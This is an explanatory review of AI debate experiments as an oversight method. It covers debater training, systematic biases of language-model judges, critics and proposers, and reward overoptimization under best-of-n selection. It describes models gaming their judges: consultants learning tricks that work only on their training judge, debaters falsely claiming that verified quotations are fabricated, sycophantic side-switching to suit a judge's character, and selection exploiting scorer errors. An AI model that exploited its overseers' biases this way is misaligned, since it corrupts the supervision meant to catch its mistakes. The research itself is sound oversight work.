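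The team fine-tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier projects by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The judge learned to reproduce the human judges' verdicts and confidence. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, so it learned from people's mistakes as well, unlike Radhakrishnan's judge, which was trained on the correct answers. Training on human verdicts makes the judge a closer stand-in for a human judge. It also makes the experiment more realistic, because nobody has an answer key for the questions debate is meant for.

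After fine-tuning, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated, meaning when it was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers read its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names, because those probabilities were more reliable than the percentages it wrote out.

### How the debaters learned

The debaters began as a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that could read long texts. The team first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo. The resulting model then debated copies of itself, with each side giving two speeches.

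To compare alternative speeches, the researchers had one side write two different openings and two different follow-ups to each, which produced four versions of the debate. After each version, the judge gave its confidence in that side's answer. That confidence was the follow-up's reward, and an opening's reward was the average confidence across the two versions that began with it. Each question yielded three pairs of speeches for each side, and both speeches in a pair defended the same answer at the same point in the debate.

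The team trained on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that teaches a model to favor the better of two texts. Standard DPO uses only the fact that one text was better. The modified version also uses how much better it was. Training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

L = H(P, Pθ) + α · S

P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁)

Pθ = σ(β · [log(πθ(y₀)/πref(y₀)) − log(πθ(y₁)/πref(y₁))])

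- y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, and r₀ and r₁ are their rewards. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.
- P is the target, or how strongly the model should favor y₀. The constant γ, set to 7, controls how much a difference in the judge's confidence counts.
- πθ(y) is the probability that the model in training would write speech y, and πref(y) is the same probability for a reference copy from before this stage. Pθ therefore measures how far training has shifted the model toward y₀ and away from y₁. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how large a shift is needed to reach the target.
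- H is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when Pθ equals P.
- S is a penalty that shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the better speech. Its weight, α, is only 0.005. The formula printed in the paper adds the probability of the better speech itself, which would discourage that speech, so the sign is probably a misprint.

If the judge is 75% confident after one speech and 55% after the other, the target is σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 80%. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference copy, so both logarithms are zero, Pθ is 50% and the cross-entropy is 0.69. The cross-entropy falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the expression in square brackets reaches 2.8, which means the odds of writing the first speech instead of the second have grown by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16. If training raised that expression to 6, the cross-entropy would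 rise to 0.64.

If the judge's confidence were 75% and 73%, the target would be only 53.5%, and the odds would need to grow by a factor of 1.3. Standard DPO treats both pairs as a clear win for the first speech, and its loss keeps falling the further the model shifts toward that speech. The modified loss stops a nearly even comparison from changing the model as much as a decisive one.

The researchers also tried rewarding a debater with the log odds of the judge's confidence, the same scale that Radhakrishnan used. This debater beat one trained with standard DPO 71% of the time, but won only 42% of the time against the one rewarded with the judge's plain confidence. The log-odds reward increases more when the judge's confidence rises from 89% to 99% than when it rises from 50% to 60%, while the plain-confidence reward increases by the same amount in both cases.

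### A four-point rise

Training raised the debater's win rate against the average of all the saved versions from 31% to 67%. The final version beat the starting version in 82.5% of match-ups, in which each debater argued both sides of a question.

Judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the final version of the debater than with the starting one, a difference of about 17 of the 433 test questions. The team found this highly significant (p < 10⁻⁶). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, calls the improvement modest. It is also small compared with the debater's increase in wins over its starting version. If the debater had mostly become better at defending right answers, that increase should have raised accuracy much more, so most of what it learned must have helped it almost as much when it defended wrong ones.

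Even so, the model's own opinion explains only part of the right answer's advantage. The earlier work on selection had left open whether the right answer has an advantage only when the model already believes it. Arnesen and colleagues asked the starting debater which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. The judge was right after 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% on the others, which is still well above chance. Accuracy rose with debater skill on both sets.

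The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with the starting consultant 36% of the time and with the final one about half the time, but its accuracy did not rise. A consultant's win rate is the average of how often the judge sides with it when it is right and when it is wrong, while accuracy depends on the difference between those two rates. Since the average rose by about 14 points and the difference stayed the same, training must have made the judge about 14 points more likely to side with a consultant, whether the consultant was right or wrong.

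Khan and colleagues had instead found a decline in accuracy, but their judge already accepted nearly every correct answer that a consultant argued for. The fine-tuned judge accepted consultants' answers less readily at first, so it could improve both when the consultant was right and when the consultant was wrong. The earlier judge's tendency to agree therefore probably caused some of the decline.

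### Did rebuttal do any work?

A judge might do better with debate than with consultancy simply because it hears a case for each answer. To separate this from the effect of the debaters answering each other, Arnesen and colleagues added two comparisons using the same trained consultants. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the researchers combine its two scores. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Accuracy over the whole course of training was:

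| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, read separately | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate appeared without any interaction between the two sides. The other two could come from rebuttal or from training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

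To separate these explanations, the team trained another set of models for debates with one speech per side and no replies. The judge was as accurate after these debates as after the longer ones. Khan and colleagues and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not help. A one-speech debate looks the same to the judge as double consultancy, so any difference between them must come from training. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant.

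An opponent therefore seems to have mattered more during training than during the debate itself. A bare assertion can earn a consultant a good reward, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. In a debate, the same assertion looks weak because the judge reads it next to an opponent's quotation. Over many debates, this should teach a model to present evidence, even if neither side answers the other.

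The 2018 proposal relied on an opponent to expose a lie, but in this experiment the judge mostly compared two collections of evidence. That works when the right answer has more or better passages to quote, but it would not help when a false answer also has good passages and someone has to explain why they mislead, as in the story of Dan and the prison.

### What the debaters wrote

The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting version's. The consultants' use of quotations fell by 70%, although that trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech repeated material from the first. Arnesen and colleagues take the debaters' use of evidence as a sign that training for debate encourages more informative arguments.

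The amount of quoted text may also explain why the two studies disagree. Radhakrishnan found that it stayed roughly constant during training, and judge accuracy did not clearly rise with debater skill. In the New York study, quoted text nearly doubled and accuracy rose. A judge that can't read the story benefits from seeing more of it, almost regardless of how well the debaters argue. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a plausible explanation. If it is right, the four-point gain came from a small model learning to quote, and a stronger model that already quotes well would have less to gain.

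The transcripts are less impressive than the counts. The paper prints debates on two randomly chosen questions, one of which is whether a man meant to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The trained debater arguing for the temporary arrangement quoted the man rehearsing "Will you be provisionally mine?", which is strong evidence. It then told the judge that its opponent's quotation did not appear in the story, although the software had marked it as verified, and the wording it offered as a correction was identical. To show the man's commitment to marriage, the opponent quoted a long passage in which he kicks a broken elevator door. That passage adds to the count of quoted words but is irrelevant to the question.

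In the other debate, the trained debater complained in its opening speech that its opponent lacked evidence, before it could have read any of the opponent's case. If such attacks are typical, it isn't surprising that rebuttal made no difference. The starting version was worse, often repeating the same few sentences until it ran out of space, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing repetition with quotations. Two debates can't show how common any of this was. The researchers thought that apparent rebuttals occurred but had little effect on the verdict.

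The four-point gain in accuracy was measured with the same judge that supplied the training rewards. That doesn't make the gain spurious, because accuracy depends on an answer key that the rewards never used, and a trick that worked equally well for both answers would not have raised it. But the gain could depend on how this particular judge reads evidence. The researchers also had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the same models. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. So the debaters had learned to argue in ways that persuaded both judges, while much of what the consultants had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained with. However, the paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o's judgments also became more accurate.

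Judge accuracy does not measure whether the debaters themselves seek the truth, although Arnesen and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well debate produces "truth-seeking behavior". The experimenter told the debaters which answer to defend, half of their training was practice in defending wrong answers, and a false accusation earned the same reward as a true one if the judge believed it. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael makes the same distinction between making the supervisor more accurate and the goal of training models that are more accurate themselves. Measuring the models' own accuracy requires debaters that choose their own answers, as in the later proposer-critic experiments of Kenton and colleagues.

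## Which weaknesses of a model judge can win a debate?

Much of what the consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' study learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge they trained with. Language model judges make several systematic errors, and a debater can benefit even from one that nobody knows about.

Suppose that 20% of a debater's arguments share some trait, such as a bulleted list, and that the scoring model always prefers an argument with the trait to one without it. If the scoring model chooses from four arguments, the one it picks has the trait 59% of the time. With sixteen arguments, this rises to 97% (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A weaker preference also makes the trait more common among the chosen arguments, but by less.

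Selecting for the trait also excludes better arguments. On average, about three of the sixteen candidates have it, so the scoring model is choosing the best of about three. If argument quality follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the trait, the best of sixteen is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, but the selected argument is only about 0.8 above. When both debaters go through the same selection, neither gains an advantage from the trait, but the judge reads weaker arguments from both.

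### Position in the prompt

Some judges favor whichever answer comes first in the prompt, and others favor the second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which judges changed 25% to 50% of their verdicts when the two answers switched places. They then tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired answers that human experts have compared, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge with no preference for either position would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. These were recent models in spring 2026, so the problem has shrunk in some judges but has not disappeared.

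Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges, but both gave nearly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test.

The standard control is to have the judge read each debate twice, with the order switched the second time, and average the results. Khan and colleagues did this in all their experiments with model judges. They kept names and answer letters out of the debaters' prompts so that no argument referred to its own position and they could swap the two sides without running a new debate.

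Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders stops a debater from gaining by its position. But if the judge picks the first answer both times, each side gets one win, and the result is no more informative than a coin toss. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident in debates where swapping the answers changed its choice. Its confidence in those debates was lower than usual on average, but in about a quarter of them it was still above 98%.

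When debaters speak in turn, the order of their arguments can't be switched, because the second speaker's argument responds to the first's. In the turn-taking debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, significantly favored the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. Some of this may be a fair reward for a good reply, since the second speaker gets one more chance to attack and the first can't answer its final speech. Most debate experiments avoid the problem by having both sides write at the same time.

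### Length and formatting

A preference for length had confused Khan and colleagues' early results, so they measured it in a small tournament with debaters instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings rose with length. For the main experiments, they asked for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. The longest allowed argument is still about twice the length of the shortest, so selection can still favor length. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism continued to write longer ones within the limit.

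Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether model judges still prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in their 21 judges, with the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length always below 0.011. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. The right verdict was a tie, but three judges clearly preferred the padded version.

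The two tests measure different things because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, while Soumik kept the content the same and changed only the length. Soumik's test is closer to best-of-n selection, where the candidates are often versions of the same case. Soumik also compared answers formatted with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. The table shows results, in percentage points, for the five judges that appear in both studies.

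| Judge | Position: distance from choosing the first answer half the time (Norman and colleagues) | Length: preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Formatting: preference for the formatted answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | +24 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | −12 | +68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | +44 | +40 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | −4 | +10 |

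The last two columns show how often the judge chose the longer or formatted answer minus how often it chose the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least position bias of all 21 judges but the strongest preference for formatting of these five, so a judge that passes one check can fail another badly. The length figures are rough because they come from only 50 pairs. Soumik also tested position bias and called it negligible in all five judges, but used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed much more position bias on the real pairs that Norman and colleagues used.

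Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Word limits and switching the order of the arguments don't reduce this preference, but experimenters could strip the formatting from every argument before the judge reads it.

Soumik also tried general fixes. The most effective one combined a switched order, a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. A judge that agrees with people can also still be wrong, especially on questions that people find hard to judge.

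### Text from the judge's own family

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. Researchers often extend the term to outputs from other models in the same family. The evidence is mixed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect at 10% to 25% in a summary of known biases, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of answers about images also tended to score their own answers higher. But when Soumik had judges compare answers from Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own family. Khan and colleagues found that some debaters moved up or down the ranking when the judge changed, but there was no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model higher.

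Self-preference can't decide a debate between two copies of one model, because both sides benefit equally. It can distort Elo ratings when different models compete, so the usual advice is to use a judge from another model family. That judge will have its own biases, and it may still make some of the same mistakes as the debaters.

### Agreement and confidence

A judge may also accept unverified evidence. With their first judge prompts, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo trusted unverified quotations as much as verified ones. They took finished debates on 150 questions and relabeled verified quotations as unverified, either for the debater defending the correct answer or for the one defending the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy barely changed. After they rewrote the prompt to explain the labels and stress their importance, accuracy fell when the correct side's quotations were relabeled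 and rose when the wrong side's were.

The judge now depends on the labels, so a mistake by the quotation checker can deprive an honest debater of its best evidence, as in the debate about Dan and the prison. The checker also ignores everything outside the quotation tags, so it won't catch a debater who surrounds a genuine quotation with a false account of what it means.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists judges' preferences for answers that confirm what they already believe and for answers in an assertive tone, even when those answers are wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also lists the preference for a confident tone. Good measurements of how strong this preference is in current judges are hard to find, and none of the standard controls targets it. A debater can state a falsehood confidently within a word limit, and it sounds just as confident whether it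 comes first or second. Verified quotations help only indirectly, by giving the judge evidence to consider besides tone.

Some evidence suggests that judges favor their own opinions in debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, and had the same judge decide many debates between different models on each question. On average, about 85% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge's prior views mattered a great deal. But the verdicts could also agree because some sides are easier to defend. For example, it is hard to make a good case for a judge taking a bribe. If the judge's opinion settles most debates, the easiest way to win is to argue for the side it already favors.

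### Do debaters adapt to the judge?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested whether models would do this. The researchers first asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on 300 questions and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently when the wording changed. Before each debate, they described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might face a vindictive judge who sympathized with vigilantes.

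All four debaters abandoned their earlier view much more often when they had a description of the judge than when they had none (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where there is no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The researchers call this switching sycophancy, and it is also a sensible strategy, since the instructions told the models to convince the judge and said that winning was the main objective.

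The experiment did not show that adapting to a judge helps debaters win. The debaters addressed a character, but the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and never played that character. Since models argue less persuasively against their own views, switching sides to suit the character may even have made the debaters win less often.

None of these models were specially trained to debate, so adapting to a judge doesn't require such training. A debater assigned a position can't change sides, but it can still choose examples and a tone to suit a judge it knows about. Experimenters can leave the judge's description out of the prompt, but this only helps until training begins, because the debater can then learn from its rewards which arguments persuade the judge.

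The study also shows that arguments a judge rates more highly don't always win more often. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own earlier view. It rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though debaters won less often with them. A scoring model that rates arguments by apparent quality could therefore select ones that win less often.

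### When the judge only summarizes the critic

The controls above try to remove a particular bias. An opponent may more generally reduce the judge's tendency to agree, by giving it a reason to doubt what it has just read. But an opponent helped only three of the five judges that Elasky and colleagues tested on visible problems.

The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The proposer and critic debated each solution over two rounds. The judge came from the same developer as the debaters but could be much weaker. For example, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%.

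The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over open consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge appeared to work through the problem itself, based on its written reasoning in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
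| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The researchers consider this estimate more reliable, so they report a range of 7 to 16 points for the three successful pairs. The other two results rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not a small one.

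Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them than after consultancy, while rejecting about as many correct ones. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because a judge that accepts wrong solutions rewards the proposer for writing them. On the two Qwen pairs, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference for the larger judge and lowered the smaller judge's score by 5.6 points.

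Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions: the critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them isn't enough for the critic, because that was true of the stronger model in all five pairs.

The gpt-oss pair had the largest drop in checking. Its judge worked through the problem in 67% of the sampled cases when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening statement.

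Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so these five pairs can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the difference in outcomes. The evidence that judges checked the critic is also weaker than the table suggests. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply adopted the critic's opinion. Even when a judge writes out a calculation, its verdict may not depend on it.

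These critics could agree with a good solution. A critic rewarded for every rejection has an incentive to invent objections, and a judge that only summarizes those objections would be easy to persuade.

### Fixes that create new errors

To counter the judge's tendency to agree with the proposer, the original prompt warned that the proposer's defense was biased and told the judge to work through an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and related instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69 to 77, while its score after debate hardly changed. In a sample of debates, they found that the judge had invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to reject solutions that both debaters correctly supported. Part of debate's original advantage therefore came from a prompt that lowered the judge's score after consultancy.

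The same change hurt gpt-oss-20B in every format, partly because the model started returning verdicts that the software couldn't read. Instructions that correct one judge's bias can make another judge worse, so experimenters have to test them on each judge.

Using a better judge was more effective than changing the prompt. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the score after consultancy rose to 81 and the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The critic had mostly been making up for the weaker judge's poor checking. But debate is meant for situations where the debaters are already the strongest models available, so a stronger judge isn't an option.

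Some apparent errors by the judge are errors in the answer key. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers blamed the benchmark, and their automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of the tasks. One task required a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For January 1 to January 10, both debaters wrote programs that returned ten dates, and the judge accepted them. The test required nine, so the benchmark counted the judge's verdict as a mistake.

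## Does selecting harder for the judge's approval make answers worse?

A judge with several of these biases may still choose well between two answers, but when it picks from hundreds, its favorite is more likely to be one it has badly overrated. *Overoptimization* means optimizing for a score so hard that the score keeps rising while the thing it is supposed to measure gets worse. Researchers measured this in ordinary training before anyone looked for it in debate, and they also developed a way to measure how hard an experiment selects for a high score.

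### The score rises while the quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which score a response by predicting how much people would like it. Asking people about every response would have cost too much, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used the smaller models' scores to select responses from GPT-3 models or to train the GPT-3 models.

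With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while the true quality rose, peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues saw the same curve in 2026 when they trained a model against a language model judge with no critic. For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality, R, followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the selection pressure, which the next formula defines. The constant α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the selected responses are no better than the model's ordinary ones. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had higher peaks, and so did reward models with more training data.

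Random error alone would not make quality fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, each extra point of score then includes half a point of real quality, so selecting harder still improves answers, but by less than the score rises. Quality can fall only if the scorer's errors are worse among the responses it scores highest. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

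### How much pressure is the best of sixteen?

The usual measure of pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection it has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a particular response. Selection makes that response n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 16, the model's highest-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and the median response about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which works out to

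log n − (n − 1)/n.

Khan and colleagues used n = 16 in their main comparison, which gives a pressure of 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84. The pressure is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n = 60,000. Because pressure grows with the logarithm of n, each equal increase in pressure takes many more samples than the last.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. If a model writes the same answer sixteen times, selection changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. The paper also shows that a selected response can outscore an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. A win rate measured this way soon approaches its maximum as n increases, even though the selection pressure can keep growing.

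The safe amount of selection pressure depends on the scorer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models and n up to 8,192. They trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000. The best quality that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. In their theory, selection pressure should grow with log M, because less gives up possible gains and more risks overoptimization. A debate judge is usually a general-purpose model following a prompt, with no known M for the task, so experimenters can't calculate a safe n and have to find it by trial.

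### A tree of answers, critiques and rebuttals

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) is the first research output from the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group. It tests for overoptimization in debates between a proposer and a critic. Earlier selection experiments had assigned the answers to be debated and measured the judge's accuracy. In this study the proposer wrote its own answers, and the main result was the accuracy of those answers.

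The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with GLM-5.2 in some further tests. The judges were weaker models with open weights. Qwen3.6-35B was the judge in the main results, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B were also used. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of the colored-grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used), and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs). The researchers kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right at least occasionally but in no more than 60% of its attempts, so that a better choice of answer could make a difference.

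For each question, the proposer wrote 50 answers. The critic wrote 50 critiques of each answer, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost roughly $500 per question with Sonnet 4.6. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was correct, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

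Khan and colleagues had scored each argument against a dummy reply. Gould and colleagues instead scored answers by how well they held up against real critiques, working from the end of the debate back to the beginning:

1. The judge scores every combination of an answer and a critique.
2. For each answer, the critic's best-of-m selection gives more weight to the critiques that lower the score most. With m = 1, every critique has equal weight.
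3. The weighted average of the scores becomes the answer's value.
4. The proposer's best-of-n selection gives more weight to the answers with the highest values.
5. Answer accuracy is the probability that the selected answer is correct.

When there are rebuttals, the procedure first selects those that raise the score most. All the text already exists, so the researchers can vary n and m separately.

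An invented example shows why the critic's strength matters. The judge gives a polished wrong answer 0.9 on its own, and 0.6, 0.5 or 0.1 depending on which of three critiques it reads. It gives a right answer 0.7 on its own, and 0.7, 0.6 or 0.05 depending on which of three other critiques it reads. The critique that lowers the right answer's score to 0.05 is spurious, but the judge believes it.

| Critic | Value of the wrong answer | Value of the right answer | Selected |
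|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.700 | Wrong |
| Average critique | 0.400 | 0.450 | Right |
| Best of 2 | 0.289 | 0.306 | Right |
| Best of 3 | 0.222 | 0.217 | Wrong |
| Always the most damaging | 0.100 | 0.050 | Wrong |

The critiques in the "best of" rows are drawn with replacement, as in the study, so a best-of-3 critic doesn't always find the most damaging one. An average critic corrects the judge's mistake, but a critic that selects harder brings it back because it more often picks the one critique that wrongly persuades the judge. A good rebuttal could correct the mistake again. If answering the spurious critique raised the right answer's score from 0.05 to 0.55, and no rebuttal could help the wrong answer, the judge would choose the right answer even with the harshest critic.

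### Three tasks, three results

On the ten programming problems, overoptimization appeared almost at once. With no critic, the proposer's win rate rose and its accuracy fell as the researchers raised n from 1 to 20. The pressure at n = 20 is only about 2.05, a small fraction of the range Gao and colleagues explored. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.

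On the ARC puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even without a critic. A rebuttal round helped here too. So harder selection doesn't always make answers worse, even when the judge is weak.

On the Lean proofs, a critic again lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. But adding a rebuttal made the proposer win more often while being right less often. Gould and colleagues don't explain the difference, though their prompts suggest one reason. A programming rebuttal can trace the code on the critic's example, and the judge can follow the steps. In Lean, the dispute is often over whether a library contains a certain lemma or whether a command finishes a proof, and the judge had no proof checker. The proposer was also told never to concede, so it defended incorrect proofs as firmly as correct ones.

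Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters were not selected for winning, found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the judge's verdicts on programming and logic. The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. To select well, the judge only has to rank answers to the same question correctly. If it scores a right answer at 0.3 and a wrong one at 0.2, it rejects both and is 50% accurate, but selection still picks the right answer. A rebuttal could therefore improve the ranking while changing few verdicts.

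Debate also uses many more words than a single answer, so some of the gain could have come from extra computation. To check this, Gould and colleagues let the proposer think for up to the length of the longest debate before answering. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. But debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, where accuracy with extra thinking still fell under harder selection. Extra thinking did better than debate on the Lean proofs.

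The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. It also held on the programming problems when the judge could reason before its verdict, although the reasoning made selection without a critic more accurate. But with so few questions, the differences between the three tasks could depend heavily on which problems were included.

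### Does a stronger critic help?

In the 2018 proposal, both sides improve together, and each learns to find the other's weak points. Gould and colleagues found no evidence that both sides need to improve. Adding a critic often helped a lot, but selecting the best of ten critiques instead of averaging them made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. Selecting the best rebuttals also made almost no difference. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from optimizing the proposer against a fixed critic.

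The method could easily have missed a small effect. Choosing the best of ten from a pool of fifty puts about 65% of the weight on the five most damaging critiques, so the result depends on a handful of texts and is noisy. In the programming debates with rebuttals, stronger critics seemed to help once the proposer was under heavy selection, but the difference was within the margin of error. Gould and colleagues say the results don't settle whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. They suggest optimizing the critic may matter only when the proposer has started to exploit the fixed critic, which hadn't clearly happened at the selection pressures they used.

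The effect also varied between problems, which the average doesn't show. A stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten programming problems. Gould and colleagues attribute this to critics that computed a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output.

Their example of success is less reassuring than they suggest. The problem is to find the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the center. The proposer guessed a formula that fits the one sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and decided that the formula matched them all, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In a strong critique, the critic took a star with two arms of length one and claimed that the correct answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, which brought the score down to zero.

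The formula and the critique are both wrong in that case, because the correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches one end and the second returns to the center. From there, the walk needs three more steps on average to reach the other end. The weak critique found no error because its own calculation for the same case gave 6. Selection had therefore favored a critique whose miscalculation happened to support the right verdict. If the proposer's formula had correctly given 5, the same confident "4" could have made the judge reject a correct program. The judge's score can't distinguish a real counterexample from an invented one unless the judge does the arithmetic, and this judge had to answer in a single word.

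On another problem, optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. The program was wrong, but even the strongest critique failed to prove it. It alleged several flaws and worked through two specific inputs, but concluded that the program handled both correctly. The critics had their reasoning mode switched off to save money, so their search for errors appeared in the text the judge read. Gould and colleagues note that after reading several false alarms, the judge may not believe a critic that then finds a real flaw.

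### Averaging out the judge's mistakes

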